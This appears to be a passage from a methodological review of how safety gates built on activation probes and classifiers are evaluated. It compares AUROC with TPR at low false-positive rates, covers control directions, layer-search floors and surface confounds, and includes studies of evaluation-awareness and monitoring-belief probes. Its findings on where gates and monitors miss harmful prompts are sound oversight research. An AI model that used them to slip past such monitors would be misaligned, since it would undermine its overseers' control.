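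The main comparison is between two ways of finding a direction from max-pooled activations. One uses the mean-difference direction, and the other starts from that direction and turns it step by step to increase a smoothed AUROC on the fitting prompts. Plain AUROC counts each pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt as either right or wrong, so a tiny turn usually leaves it unchanged. The smoothed version gives each pair a value between 0 and 1 that rises with the gap between the two scores, so the program can compute which way to turn the direction.

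Averaged over the 12 models, the optimised direction has an AUROC of 0.982 and a TPR of 0.797 at 1% FPR. The mean-difference direction has an AUROC of 0.975 and a TPR of 0.706 at the same FPR. The table shows these results alongside those of four safety classifiers on the same evaluation prompts. It compares each TPR with the one the normal formula gives for the same AUROC if both classes have equal spreads.

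| Score | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR from the equal-spread formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.89 |
| Optimised direction, mean of 12 models | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.74 |
| Mean-difference direction, mean of 12 models | 0.975 | 0.706 | 0.67 |
| Latent Guard (reads activations) | 0.959 | 0.576 | 0.55 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 0.304 | 0.44 |

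Llorente-Saguer emphasises that the two directions differ more than ten times as much in TPR (0.091) as in AUROC (0.007). With equal spreads, the formula gives a TPR difference of 0.067 for the same two AUROCs, so the large ratio arises mostly because the AUROCs are near 1 and is only weak evidence about the shape of these particular scores. The TPR is still worth reporting, because few readers would guess from AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982 that one gate misses 29% of harmful prompts and the other 20%.

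The averages also hide considerable differences between models. The optimised direction has an AUROC of 0.980 on the Llama-3.2 base model and 0.981 on the Qwen2.5 variant without refusal, but it catches 82% of harmful prompts on the first and 72% on the second, though the 72% figure is especially uncertain. Against Alpaca, the optimised direction catches 87% of the harmful prompts from AdvBench but only 60% of those from HarmBench. The average of 0.797 is weighted towards AdvBench, which supplies 370 of the 670 harmful evaluation prompts and is also the source on which the direction was fitted.

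In the worst cases, a score can separate the two classes better than chance overall and still be useless as a gate. Perplexity has an effective AUROC of 0.667 on the Qwen2.5 variant without refusal, but it catches only 0.1% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR. A gate that acted on a random 1% of prompts would catch ten times as many.

### Why ShieldGemma falls so far short

ShieldGemma's TPR of 0.304 is well below the 0.44 that equal spreads would give, and the results by source explain the difference. Against Alpaca alone, where the harmless prompts are everyday instructions, its TPR at 1% FPR ranges from 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the source of the harmful prompts. Against XSTest alone, where the harmless prompts look harmful, it ranges from 0.15 to 0.31. Weighted by the number of prompts in each source, ShieldGemma catches about 90% of harmful prompts against Alpaca and about 26% against XSTest.

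The AUROC combines these two situations in proportion to their size. Weighted in the same way, it is about 0.994 against Alpaca and 0.830 against XSTest. Two thirds of the harmless evaluation prompts come from Alpaca and one third from XSTest, and

(2/3) × 0.994 + (1/3) × 0.830 = 0.939

which is the reported AUROC. The TPR at 1% FPR does not average out like this. The threshold has to leave only seven or eight of the 750 harmless prompts above it, and most of the highest-scoring ones are likely to come from XSTest. A third of the harmless prompts therefore largely determines the threshold for all of them, and the TPR for the whole set ends up close to the figure for XSTest alone.

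A wide negative class typically arises because harmless traffic contains many kinds of prompts, and a small group with high scores is enough to create a long upper tail. Which group this is depends on the score used. The optimised directions catch more harmful prompts when the negatives come from XSTest than when they come from Alpaca, so Alpaca's everyday instructions are the harder negatives for them.

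### Moving a direction to another model

The gap between the two measures was largest when Llorente-Saguer fitted a mean-difference direction on one variant of a model and used it on another. An operator might do this to avoid refitting a gate after a model update. In three of the four families, using the base model's direction on the other two variants lowered AUROC by at most 0.010.

Instruction tuning turns Gemma-3's harm direction by a large angle. On the instruction-tuned model, the base model's direction has an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a direction fitted on that model itself. At a 1% FPR, the base model's direction has a TPR of 0.175, compared with 0.751 for the fitted one. On the variant without refusal, the AUROC is 0.900 and the TPR is 0.100. Despite their high AUROCs, these two gates miss 82% and 90% of harmful prompts at that FPR.

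If the two classes had equal spreads, these AUROCs would give TPRs of 0.37 and 0.30. More than half of the drop in TPR on the instruction-tuned model follows from the lower AUROC, and the rest must come from the shape of the distributions. If both classes were normal, the harmless scores would need to be about 1.5 times as spread out as the harmful ones to produce an AUROC of 0.922 and a TPR of 0.175 together. This may be because the old direction picks up variation among harmless prompts that is unrelated to harm.

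Transferring a direction between models can also lower the TPR sharply while hardly changing the AUROC. When Llorente-Saguer applied the direction from the Llama-3.2 variant without refusal to the instruction-tuned model, the AUROC was 0.985 instead of 0.988, but the TPR was 0.679 instead of 0.827. Under the formula for normal distributions with equal spreads, the TPR would have fallen by about 0.04. Anyone who checked only the AUROC after such a transfer would probably conclude that the gate still worked as before.

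### Technical conversations with sensitive words

The same problem occurs with larger models and more elaborate probes. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) studies streaming probes, which update their score at every token as the model writes its answer. The conversations are mainly about biological and chemical weapons. Legitimate experts in these fields use much of the same vocabulary as attackers, so harmless conversations can receive very high scores.

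He and colleagues trace many false alarms to how the probe learns to combine its scores. The baseline, from Cunningham and colleagues, averages the token scores over windows of 16 tokens and, during training, gives the highest-scoring windows by far the most weight. A single passage with a few sensitive terms can therefore decide the result for a long conversation. The new method trains on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, so one passage is no longer enough. It also penalizes isolated jumps in the score during harmless conversations.

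The baseline already had an AUROC of 97.40%, and the new method removed 31.2% of the remaining distance to 100%, raising it to about 98.2%. He and colleagues report that the TPR at 1% FPR improved by 35.55%, but they do not make clear whether this is a relative gain or one in percentage points. Either way, the gain is much larger than the AUROCs alone would suggest. If the two classes' scores had equal spreads, the TPR would rise by about 8 points, or 11% in relative terms. The larger gain fits their explanation, because a method that mainly lowers the scores of the most alarming harmless conversations shortens the upper tail of the negative class, where the threshold lies. They acknowledge that long professional conversations full of technical terms still cause false alarms.

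### Borderline prompts

Test sets with many obvious cases can raise the AUROC without making a gate better on the difficult ones. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested this on nine instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and prompts from seven safety benchmarks. At every layer of the model, the probe measures in three ways how far the last token's vector lies on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary. A logistic regression then turns 39 summary numbers, such as the share of layers on the unsafe side, into one score.

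On the full test set, the multi-layer probe has a mean AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.941 for a probe on the best single layer. At 1% FPR, their TPRs are 0.409 and 0.341, so both gates miss most harmful prompts. For the multi-layer probe, the normal formula with equal spreads fits well at 5% FPR, giving a TPR of 0.77 against a measured 0.75. At 3% it gives 0.70 against 0.64, and at 1% it gives 0.53 against 0.41. A long upper tail in the scores of harmless prompts would produce a shortfall that grows like this as the FPR shrinks.

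Sim and Park also compared the probes on the 30% of test prompts for which the single-layer probe was least certain, meaning that its estimated probability of harm was closest to 0.5. On these prompts, the multi-layer probe has an AUROC of 0.826 but a TPR of only 0.159 at 1% FPR, so it misses 84% of the harmful ones. The single-layer probe has an AUROC of 0.758 and a TPR of 0.077 at the same FPR. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single-layer probe, because its own uncertainty determined which prompts were included.

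The probe does even worse on prompts from a benchmark it wasn't trained on. When Sim and Park left one of the three hardest benchmarks out of training and tested on it, the multi-layer probe had a mean AUROC of 0.821 and caught about 10% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR. A simpler version that used only the distances to the two class averages had an AUROC of 0.837, and its TPR at 5% FPR was 0.375, compared with 0.291 for the multi-layer probe. The simpler version had done much worse than the multi-layer probe on the ordinary test set.

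### Partial AUROC

One remedy is to measure only the part of the ROC curve that matters. The partial AUROC, which McClish proposed for medical tests in 1989, is the area under the curve between an FPR of 0 and a chosen limit f. This area is at most f, so dividing it by f gives a number between 0 and 1, the average TPR over that range.

In the nine-prompt example, the curve has a height of 0.50 between FPRs of 0 and 0.2, and 0.75 between 0.2 and 0.4. With a limit of 0.4, the partial area is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.25, and dividing by 0.4 gives 0.625. Counting pairs gives the same result if we use only the highest-scoring 40% of negatives, which are the two at 0.7 and 0.5. Two of the four positives outscore the first and three outscore the second, so the positive scores higher in 5 of 8 pairs. The divided partial AUROC is therefore the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative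 from the top-scoring share f of negatives.

In the three examples with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.98, the partial AUROC up to 1% FPR, divided by 0.01, is about 0.59 when both classes have equal spread, 0.24 when the negatives are more spread out, and 0.85 when the positives are. The undivided areas in the last two cases are 0.0024 and 0.0085, so the difference between a poor gate and a good one below 1% FPR changes the full AUROC by only about 0.006.

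Published partial AUROCs are not always comparable. Some software, including scikit-learn, rescales the partial area so that a random score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. On that scale, the example with wide negatives has a partial AUROC of 0.62 instead of 0.24. A small change in the false positive rate limit can also reverse the ranking of two scores if their ROC curves cross near it.

The partial AUROC still weights all FPRs within its range equally. With a limit of 1%, the FPRs below 0.1% make up only a tenth of the average. He et al. use a log-space AUROC, the area under the curve with a logarithmic FPR axis. Each tenfold step has the same weight, so the range from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. In their results, the log-space AUROC closely follows the TPR at 1% FPR. However, a logarithmic axis can't include zero, and the result depends on where the axis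 starts. If it starts at 0.01%, a random score gets about 0.11, so a log-space AUROC of 0.8 can't be compared directly with an ordinary AUROC of 0.8.

### What a TPR at one fixed FPR leaves out

The TPR at 1% FPR is easier to understand than any of these areas, but it depends on few prompts. Llorente-Saguer's evaluation uses 750 harmless prompts, a fairly large set for this kind of study, but the 1% threshold still depends on the seven or eight with the highest scores. Sim and Park's test set contains about 400 prompts from the three hardest benchmarks in each run, so at most four harmless prompts can lie above the 1% threshold. The AUROC is usually steadier because it uses every pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt.

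The ranking of two scores can also change with the FPR at which they are compared. On those hardest benchmarks, Sim and Park compared the single-layer probe with a simple combination of linear scores from all layers. The combination has the higher AUROC (0.886 against 0.868) and the higher TPR at 5% FPR (0.480 against 0.435). At 1% FPR, its TPR is slightly lower (0.187 against 0.200). That difference is small compared with the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that the single-layer probe is better for strict gates. But reporting only the figures at 1% would hide the combination's advantage at 5%, where a gate that escalates prompts to a second check might well operate.

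A TPR at a fixed FPR means little without a description of the harmless prompts used to measure it. At 1% FPR, ShieldGemma's TPR is 90% when the harmless prompts come from Alpaca and 26% when they come from XSTest. Llorente-Saguer recommends that studies state which harmless prompts they used and report the TPR at the lowest FPR that those prompts can support. Measuring the TPR of a gate that may act on only 0.05% of harmless traffic takes far more harmless prompts than most studies have, because even with 2,000 of them, only one would score above the threshold.

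## Can a weak direction in the activations have a high AUROC?

A direction can have a high AUROC and still be weak in any of three senses. The gap between the classes along the direction may be tiny compared with the size of the activations. The direction may separate the classes no better than a control direction designed to carry no information about harm. Or many other directions may separate the classes about as well, so its AUROC is poor evidence of how the model represents harm. The TPR at a fixed FPR does not rule out these weaknesses either, because it too depends only on the order of the scores.

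### A small gap between the classes

Suppose harmful prompts score 0.1 higher on average than harmless ones along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.03 within each class. Along another direction, the gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. In both cases d′ is 3.33, so for normally distributed scores the AUROC is Φ(3.33/√2), or 0.99.

If we now add random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score, the spread in the case with a gap of 0.1 grows from 0.03 to √(0.03² + 0.1²) = 0.104, because variances add. The spread is now wider than the gap, so d′ falls to 0.96 and the AUROC to about 0.75. In the case with a gap of 10, the spread grows from 3 to 3.002, and the AUROC stays at 0.99.

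Such errors can arise when an operator runs the model at a lower numerical precision than the researchers who fitted the direction, or on different hardware. Small differences in the input matter too. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reports that a different line-ending convention in a file changed how the text split into tokens, and that this alone reversed the sign of a headline result. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would widen the gap but wouldn't help, because the error is already in the activations and would grow by the same factor.

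Reporting the gap as well as the AUROC shows whether a direction is weak. For a mean-difference direction, the gap equals the length of the vector δ = μ₊ − μ₋. Activations differ in size between models and between layers of the same model, so it helps to divide the gap by the average length of the activation vectors. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, measured an average length of 393 at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 273 at layer 28. At layer 27, a gap of 0.1 would be 0.03% of the average length, and a gap of 10 would be 2.5%.

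Another measure is the share of the activations' variance that the class difference explains. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the entries. If the classes are equally common, the difference between them adds |δ|²/4 to this sum, so

share explained = (|δ|²/4) / (tr(Σ) + |δ|²/4)

Suppose the vectors have 1,024 independent entries with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and the class averages differ by 0.25 in every entry. Then |δ| is 0.25 × √1,024 = 8, and the share explained is 16/1,040, or 1.5%. Yet the mean-difference direction has a d′ of 8, so it separates the two classes almost perfectly.

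A direction is therefore not worse just because it accounts for a small share of the variance. In Llorente-Saguer's 12 models, the harm direction is nearly perpendicular (82° on average) to the direction along which harmless prompts vary most. Used as a score, that direction of greatest variance has a mean effective AUROC of only 0.665. A gate is at risk when the gap between the classes is small compared with the errors that will occur in use.

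### Why random directions separate the classes

A direction drawn at random, without looking at any labels, also separates the classes to some extent. To see how much, let u be a random unit vector with N entries. The gap between the classes along u is δ·u, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. We square this sum and average it over all random directions. Terms that contain two different entries of u average to zero, because positive and negative signs are equally likely. The squared entries of u add up to 1, so each has an average of 1/N. The mean squared gap is therefore |δ|²/N. The same steps show that the variance of the scores within a class averages tr(Σ)/N. Dividing the first result by the second gives

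typical d′² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

The number of entries cancels out. In the example with 1,024 entries, the ratio is 64/1,024, so a typical d′ is 0.25 and the AUROC is Φ(0.25/√2), or 0.57. Half of all random directions point the other way and have an AUROC of about 0.43, so their effective AUROC is also about 0.57.

Noël uses this derivation in a study of evaluation awareness, or whether a model's activations show that someone is testing it. The usual score is a projection onto the mean difference between prompts that announce a test and prompts that read like ordinary use. Noël writes that |δ|²/tr(Σ) would be about 1/N if the separation were concentrated in one direction. The measured ratio is 100 to 1,000 times larger. It predicts a mean AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, and the observed mean was 0.599.

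That is close, but Noël calls it only an order-of-magnitude account. The ratio varied by a factor of 8.2 between models, while the AUROC of random directions stayed between 0.593 and 0.605. The formula also assumes that both classes have the same covariance. This is probably false for this dataset, because the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests.

Llorente-Saguer scored the evaluation prompts with one random unit vector per model and found effective AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.74, with a mean of 0.64. The mean-difference direction did clearly better, at 0.975. The difference is even clearer at 1% FPR, where the mean-difference direction caught 71% of harmful prompts, while the random vectors caught 3% on average and never more than 8%.

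### Searching over layers raises the floor

Reporting only the best of many layers raises the AUROC that an uninformative direction would reach by chance. A common statistic in evaluation awareness research is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers. Chance inflates it both because the best layer is selected and because the absolute value counts AUROCs below 0.5 as separation too.

With 50 prompts per class, the best of 24 independent layers would typically have an effective AUROC of about 0.63 even if no layer contained any information about the class. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so there are fewer independent tries than layers. With only four independent tries, the best would typically be about 0.58.

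*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), for example, looks for signs in a model's activations that its attempt at a problem will pass. It reports the highest AUROC over all layers and discloses that the same scores were used to choose the layer. A separate validation set, like the one Llorente-Saguer used, prevents a layer from being chosen because it happened to score well on the test prompts, but it doesn't remove the real separation that random directions have.

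Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, measured this floor on 14 benchmarks. Their score projects activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct onto a mean-difference direction to detect text that breaks a rule or is unsafe. They ran the same search over layers with random directions, and the floor ranged from 0.530 to 0.714.

| Benchmark | AUROC of the mean-difference score | AUROC of random directions after the same search |
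|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.952 | 0.714 |
| WildGuard's test prompts | 0.918 | 0.612 |
| ToxicChat | 0.884 | 0.576 |
| CompliBench | 0.700 | 0.549 |
| IFEval | 0.628 | 0.530 |

An AUROC of 0.70 is well above the floor on CompliBench but would be below it on OmniCompliance. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that each study has to measure the floor for its own search. They expected the floor to fall towards 0.5 as the number of prompts grew, but on SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, it was still 0.586 with 2,000 pairs of examples. This fits the derivation above, since |δ|²/tr(Σ) doesn't depend on the number of prompts. More data removes only the part of the floor that comes from sampling.

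Correcting for the layer search doesn't always overturn a finding. In 2025, Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues reported that evaluation awareness scores rise with model size, with a correlation of 0.600 over 15 models. Noël estimated how much the search over layers alone would contribute to each score. The median contribution was 30% of the reported score, but it hardly depended on model size, and subtracting it only lowered the correlation to 0.561.

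### Label-permuted and random control directions

Comparing a direction's AUROC with that of a control direction found by the same procedure is fairer than comparing it with 0.5. Noël uses two kinds of control. One, the label-permuted control, keeps the same prompts, pooling, layer search and formula for the direction, but scrambles the labels. It adapts a 2019 proposal by John Hewitt and Percy Liang to train probes on randomised labels to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself.

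Noël applied this control to a direction that Archit Manek had published earlier in 2026. Manek's direction averages the differences between two versions of the same 204 questions, aᵢ and bᵢ. To scramble it, Noël flips the sign of each difference at random:

d(s) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

The resulting direction comes from the same activations, but the difference between the two versions has mostly cancelled out. Random signs rarely balance exactly, so with 204 pairs, about 1/√204, or 7%, of the true difference typically remains. In the example with 1,024 entries, that remainder has a length of 0.56, and the random part of the direction has a length of about 3.2. The scrambled direction would then have a d′ of about 1.4 and an effective AUROC of 0.84, far above the 0.57 of a purely random direction. A label-permuted control is therefore demanding when the classes are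 far apart, as harmful and harmless prompts often are.

Noël's other control replaces the direction at each layer with a random vector. Real directions change gradually from layer to layer, so Noël gives the random vectors the same correlation between neighbouring layers (0.89). Over longer distances, the random vectors still lose their similarity faster than real directions do. The search over layers therefore includes more independent tries, which raises the floor. A higher floor makes it easier to claim that a published direction falls short, so Noël relies mainly on the label-permuted control.

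For four Qwen2.5 models, the control directions' AUROCs were between 70% and 116% as far from 0.5 as Manek's published values. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published AUROC was 0.69, a distance of 0.190. The control's average distance was larger, at 0.220 or 0.203, depending on which of two prompt formats in Manek's released code had produced the published figure.

How researchers draw random directions can also decide the outcome, as Yen found with a much smaller dataset. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct biographies containing a deliberately altered year and had it split them into single claims. A probe trained on other data then had to separate 108 claims in which the model had restored the true year from 62 that copied the altered one. At layer 19, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.95, but the central 95% of AUROCs from random directions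 at that layer extended up to 0.92. The confidence interval describes how the probe's AUROC would vary with other claims, not whether an arbitrary direction would have done as well.

At layer 28, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. Yen compared it with 2,000 random directions and corrected for having tested 21 layers. The result was statistically significant when every direction in activation space was equally likely (adjusted p = 0.02), but the adjusted p-value rose to 0.15 when the random directions followed the covariance of the claims' activations. These directions tend to align with the dimensions in which the activations vary most, so they are a harder control if the classes also differ in those dimensions.

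### Reporting the margin over a control

The difference between a score and the average control means little without the spread of the controls. Noël therefore divides by it:

margin = (score − mean of controls) / standard deviation of controls

For Manek's smallest model, the published distance from 0.5 is 0.211. The controls average 0.148 with one prompt format, which gives a margin of 2.07, and 0.206 with the other, which gives a margin of 0.18. If a model needs a margin of at least 2 to beat the controls, none of the four models beats them with both formats. One does with one format, and two others do with the other.

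The same margin of at least 2 is hard to reach on harmful prompts. Noël tested 11 pairs of a model and a concept, which was either evaluation awareness or the distinction between harmful and harmless instructions. Only three pairs reached that margin. On the harmful and harmless instructions, the real directions had an AUROC near 1, which leaves little room for a margin. If controls reach 0.90, a direction can beat them by at most 0.10. Harder test prompts would leave more room for a difference.

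A margin over random directions can mislead if only the real direction was chosen by a search. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.8136 for the probe at its best layer, compared with 0.4764 ± 0.1023 for ten random directions at that layer. The margin is 3.3 standard deviations if the ± figure is one standard deviation. But the layer was chosen because the probe scored highest there, and the random directions had no such choice of layer. Ten random directions also give only a rough estimate of the spread.

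The average AUROC of random directions is uninformative by itself. A direction and its reverse are equally likely, so the average is close to 0.5 for any set of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds such averages at every layer of six models. Its more useful finding is that the individual random directions also stayed in a narrow band around 0.5, which suggests a low floor on its test prompts.

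Counting the controls that match or beat the real score avoids any assumption about the shape of their distribution. With K controls, Yen calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (K + 1)

The number of controls limits how small p can be. With 100 label-permuted controls, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.21 after correcting for 21 layers, so no result could have been significant. A corrected p of 0.05 would require at least 419 controls. Yen recommends that studies with few examples report the AUROC at every layer, along with controls and the AUROC of a probe fitted directly on the test data.

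### Different prompts and pooling rules give different directions

A direction can pass every control and still be one of many that would pass. To test this, Noël wrote six texts that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair surrounds the same task text and yields its own mean-difference direction.

Two directions fitted to the same pair of texts on separate halves of the tasks have a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but directions from different pairs have a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68°. All the wordings share 27% of the variance among the directions. Using more tasks would not reveal this dependence on wording, because one task is enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly (a cosine of 0.9925). Part of that stability comes from the design, which keeps the task text the same on both sides of the contrast. On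 Manek's questions, whose wording varies more, one item recovers the direction with a cosine of 0.138.

The scores change with the pair of texts used to define the direction. Pairing one evaluation text with each of three ordinary-use texts gives AUROCs of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.69 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between score and model size ranges from −0.99 to 0.94. Each correlation covers only four models, but the slopes are largely reproducible on separate halves of the scoring prompts. Noël estimates that a fair comparison of models would need about nine pairs of texts, even if the true differences between models are as large as the published ones.

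The pooling rule has a similar effect. Llorente-Saguer compared two harm directions in each of four instruction-tuned models, one fitted on max-pooled activations and the other on the last token's activations, using the same prompts and chat template. The two directions are 73° apart on average, yet both separate the classes well, even on activations pooled by the other rule.

| Model | Angle | Max-pool direction: own pooling / other pooling | Last-token direction: own pooling / other pooling |
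|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78° | 0.982 / 0.966 | 0.990 / 0.906 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 72° | 0.990 / 0.975 | 0.986 / 0.948 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77° | 0.992 / 0.996 | 0.998 / 0.921 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 63° | 0.996 / 0.994 | 0.989 / 0.985 |

A weak direction can have a high AUROC without being a separate representation of harm. If activations vary equally in all dimensions, a direction at an angle θ to the mean difference δ has a d′ equal to cos θ times that of the mean-difference direction. In the example with a d′ of 8, a direction 73° away still has a d′ of 8 × 0.29 = 2.3 and an AUROC of 0.95. Every direction within about 77° has an AUROC of at least 0.90. Most random directions have much lower AUROCs because they are much closer to 90°. The choice of direction still matters for a gate, because at 1% FPR the direction at 73° would catch only about half of harmful prompts, while the mean-difference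 direction would catch practically all of them.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which separates reasoning from memorisation, presents a more favourable case. Its mean-difference direction and the weights of a trained probe point almost the same way, although the two methods have different aims. The paper treats this agreement as stronger evidence of a simple underlying structure than the AUROC of either. This is reasonable with respect to the choice of fitting method. But both directions come from the same activations, so their agreement can't show whether other prompts or another pooling rule would have given a different direction. Llorente-Saguer's directions show that fitting methods can agree even when those other choices change the direction. Two fitting methods on the same max-pooled activations of raw prompts give directions only 9° apart on average, though one method started from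 the other's result.

### Projecting a direction out

One way to test whether a direction is the only one that separates the classes is to remove it from the activations and fit a new one. Projecting out a unit vector w changes each activation x to

x′ = x − (x · w)w

so that every prompt has the same score of zero along w. Fitting again is essential. If an old probe fails after the removal, this shows only that the old probe relied on w, and another direction may still separate the classes. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the same point: "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

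Llorente-Saguer removed the mean-difference direction from max-pooled activations of raw prompts and let the optimiser search for a new one. The AUROC on the four instruction-tuned models fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.52–0.68, no better than random directions achieve on the intact activations. With last-token pooling in the chat template, the AUROC after removal was higher, at 0.72–0.81. However, the paper reports 0.813 in one place and 0.601 in another for what appears to be the same test on Llama-3.2, so the last-token figures may be unreliable.

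Removing the last-token direction from max-pooled activations and refitting changed the AUROC by at most 0.010 on raw prompts and 0.020 on prompts in the chat template. The difference between the class averages kept at least 99% of its length on raw prompts and 89% to 98% in the template.

Llorente-Saguer concludes that the harm signal is concentrated within each way of reading the activations but lies along a different direction in each, and that probing doesn't isolate a unique feature. The second experiment adds less support for this than it may seem, because projecting out a direction at an angle θ to δ leaves sin θ of δ's length, which is 96% for 73°. Once we know two directions are that far apart, we would already expect the AUROC to stay nearly the same.

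### When a weak direction is good enough

An operator may reasonably reply that a gate needs the same prompts to fall on the same sides of the threshold every day, and that this doesn't require a large or unique direction. If the software computes scores reproducibly, a gap of 0.1 works as well as a gap of 10. With a gap of 0.1 and a spread of 0.03, the AUROC stays above 0.98 as long as added errors have a standard deviation below about 0.017, or a sixth of the gap. The operator can check this by scoring the same prompts twice, once in the setting where the researchers fitted the direction and once in production, and comparing the changes in score with the gap. This would also show whether all the scores had shifted up or down together, which matters because the threshold is fixed.

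It also doesn't matter for such a gate that other directions would work. The operator only has to keep the prompt format, layer and pooling rule used to fit the direction. For example, applying Qwen2.5's last-token direction to max-pooled activations lowers its AUROC from 0.990 to 0.906. The existence of other working directions is a more serious problem for researchers who interpret the direction as the model's concept of harm, or who compare its score between models.

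A direction's failure to beat a control also doesn't show that the information is absent from the activations, and Noël explicitly avoids that conclusion. The test set may be too small, the controls may already be near the maximum, or the direction may come from unsuitable prompts. In Yen's experiment, the probe trained on other data failed to beat random directions at 20 of 21 layers, but probes fitted directly on the claims had AUROCs of at least 0.98 at every layer. However, probes could also separate two versions of the source text that did not differ in anything Yen wanted to detect.

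Beating a control also shows only that a direction carries information about the labels. That information could come from the surface of the text, and the model may not use it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a direction with a score of 0.632 that comfortably beat its label-permuted control, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour.

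## Is the score reading harmfulness or something that comes with it?

The harmful and harmless prompts in a test usually come from different datasets, which different people compiled for different purposes. The prompts therefore differ in length, punctuation, format and vocabulary as well as in harm. Each of these other differences is a confound, meaning that it predicts the label in the test data but isn't the property the gate is supposed to detect. A score that picks up only confounds can still have an AUROC close to 1 and beat a control direction.

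A final full stop can separate the two classes almost perfectly. Every AdvBench prompt ends in one, while only 0.1% of Llorente-Saguer's Alpaca prompts have any final punctuation. A gate that acted on every prompt ending in a full stop would have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of at most 0.001, so its AUROC would be at least (1 + 1 − 0.001)/2, or 0.9995. It would also miss every harmful request in HarmBench and JailbreakBench, because none of them end in punctuation. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from all prompts before extracting any activations. Without this step, last-token pooling would mostly have compared the vector of a full stop with the vectors of ordinary words.

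### How a confound gets into a direction

A mean-difference direction combines all the differences between the two class averages. Suppose the difference δ has two perpendicular parts, one of length 1 from harm and one of length 3 from the form of the text. If the activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, d′ equals the length of δ, which is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, and the AUROC is 0.987.

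Harm raises the score by only 1/3.16 = 0.32, while form raises it by 9/3.16 = 2.85. With the threshold halfway between the two classes, at 1.58, the gate acts on these shares of prompts:

| | Form typical of the harmless dataset | Form typical of the harmful dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless content | 6% | 90% |
| Harmful content | 10% | 94% |

The gate looks good on an ordinary test, where it blocks 6% of harmless prompts and 94% of harmful ones, because that test contains each kind of content only in its usual form. It would block 90% of harmless prompts that resembled the harmful dataset and miss 90% of harmful prompts that resembled the harmless dataset. Among prompts of the same form, its AUROC would be 0.59.

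### Word counts, text length and a single tag

A bag-of-words model classifies a text by how often each word occurs, ignoring word order. In each of five rounds, Noël trained one on part of the evaluation-awareness test set and tested it on the rest. It had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. "Choice" and "choices" predicted a test prompt, while "write" and "message" predicted ordinary use. This is unsurprising, since only the test prompts are multiple-choice questions.

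The AUROC was also 0.993 for the harmful and harmless instructions that researchers commonly use to study refusal. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.799 on those instructions and 0.595 on the evaluation-awareness set.

Length and position can matter even more in conversations with agents, which are models that use tools such as web search or email. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the material that a tool returns. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position in the conversation and text length alone, without using a model, gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation of probes for such attacks.

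Sometimes a score separates the two classes by picking up a single marker in the prompts. One developer trained a probe to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored, and the probe had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting the tag that marked the user as being on the free tier lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of text of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. Steering the model along the probe's direction changed its behaviour no more than steering along a random direction, though the behaviour was too rare for a firm conclusion.

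The developer concluded that the probe was detecting the tag and not a belief about monitoring. The deletion test can't settle this, because the tag was the model's only information about which condition it was in. Deleting the tag would also have removed the basis for any such belief. A better test would be to give the same information in other words and check whether the score stays high.

### What *False Sense of Security* found

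In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) set out to show that probes for harmful prompts learn surface patterns. Their probes are linear classifiers on the last token's activations in the last layer. The probes were at least 98% accurate on models with 4 to 72 billion parameters when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

They then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful dataset and tested them on three others. The probes caught 0% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of harmless instructions.

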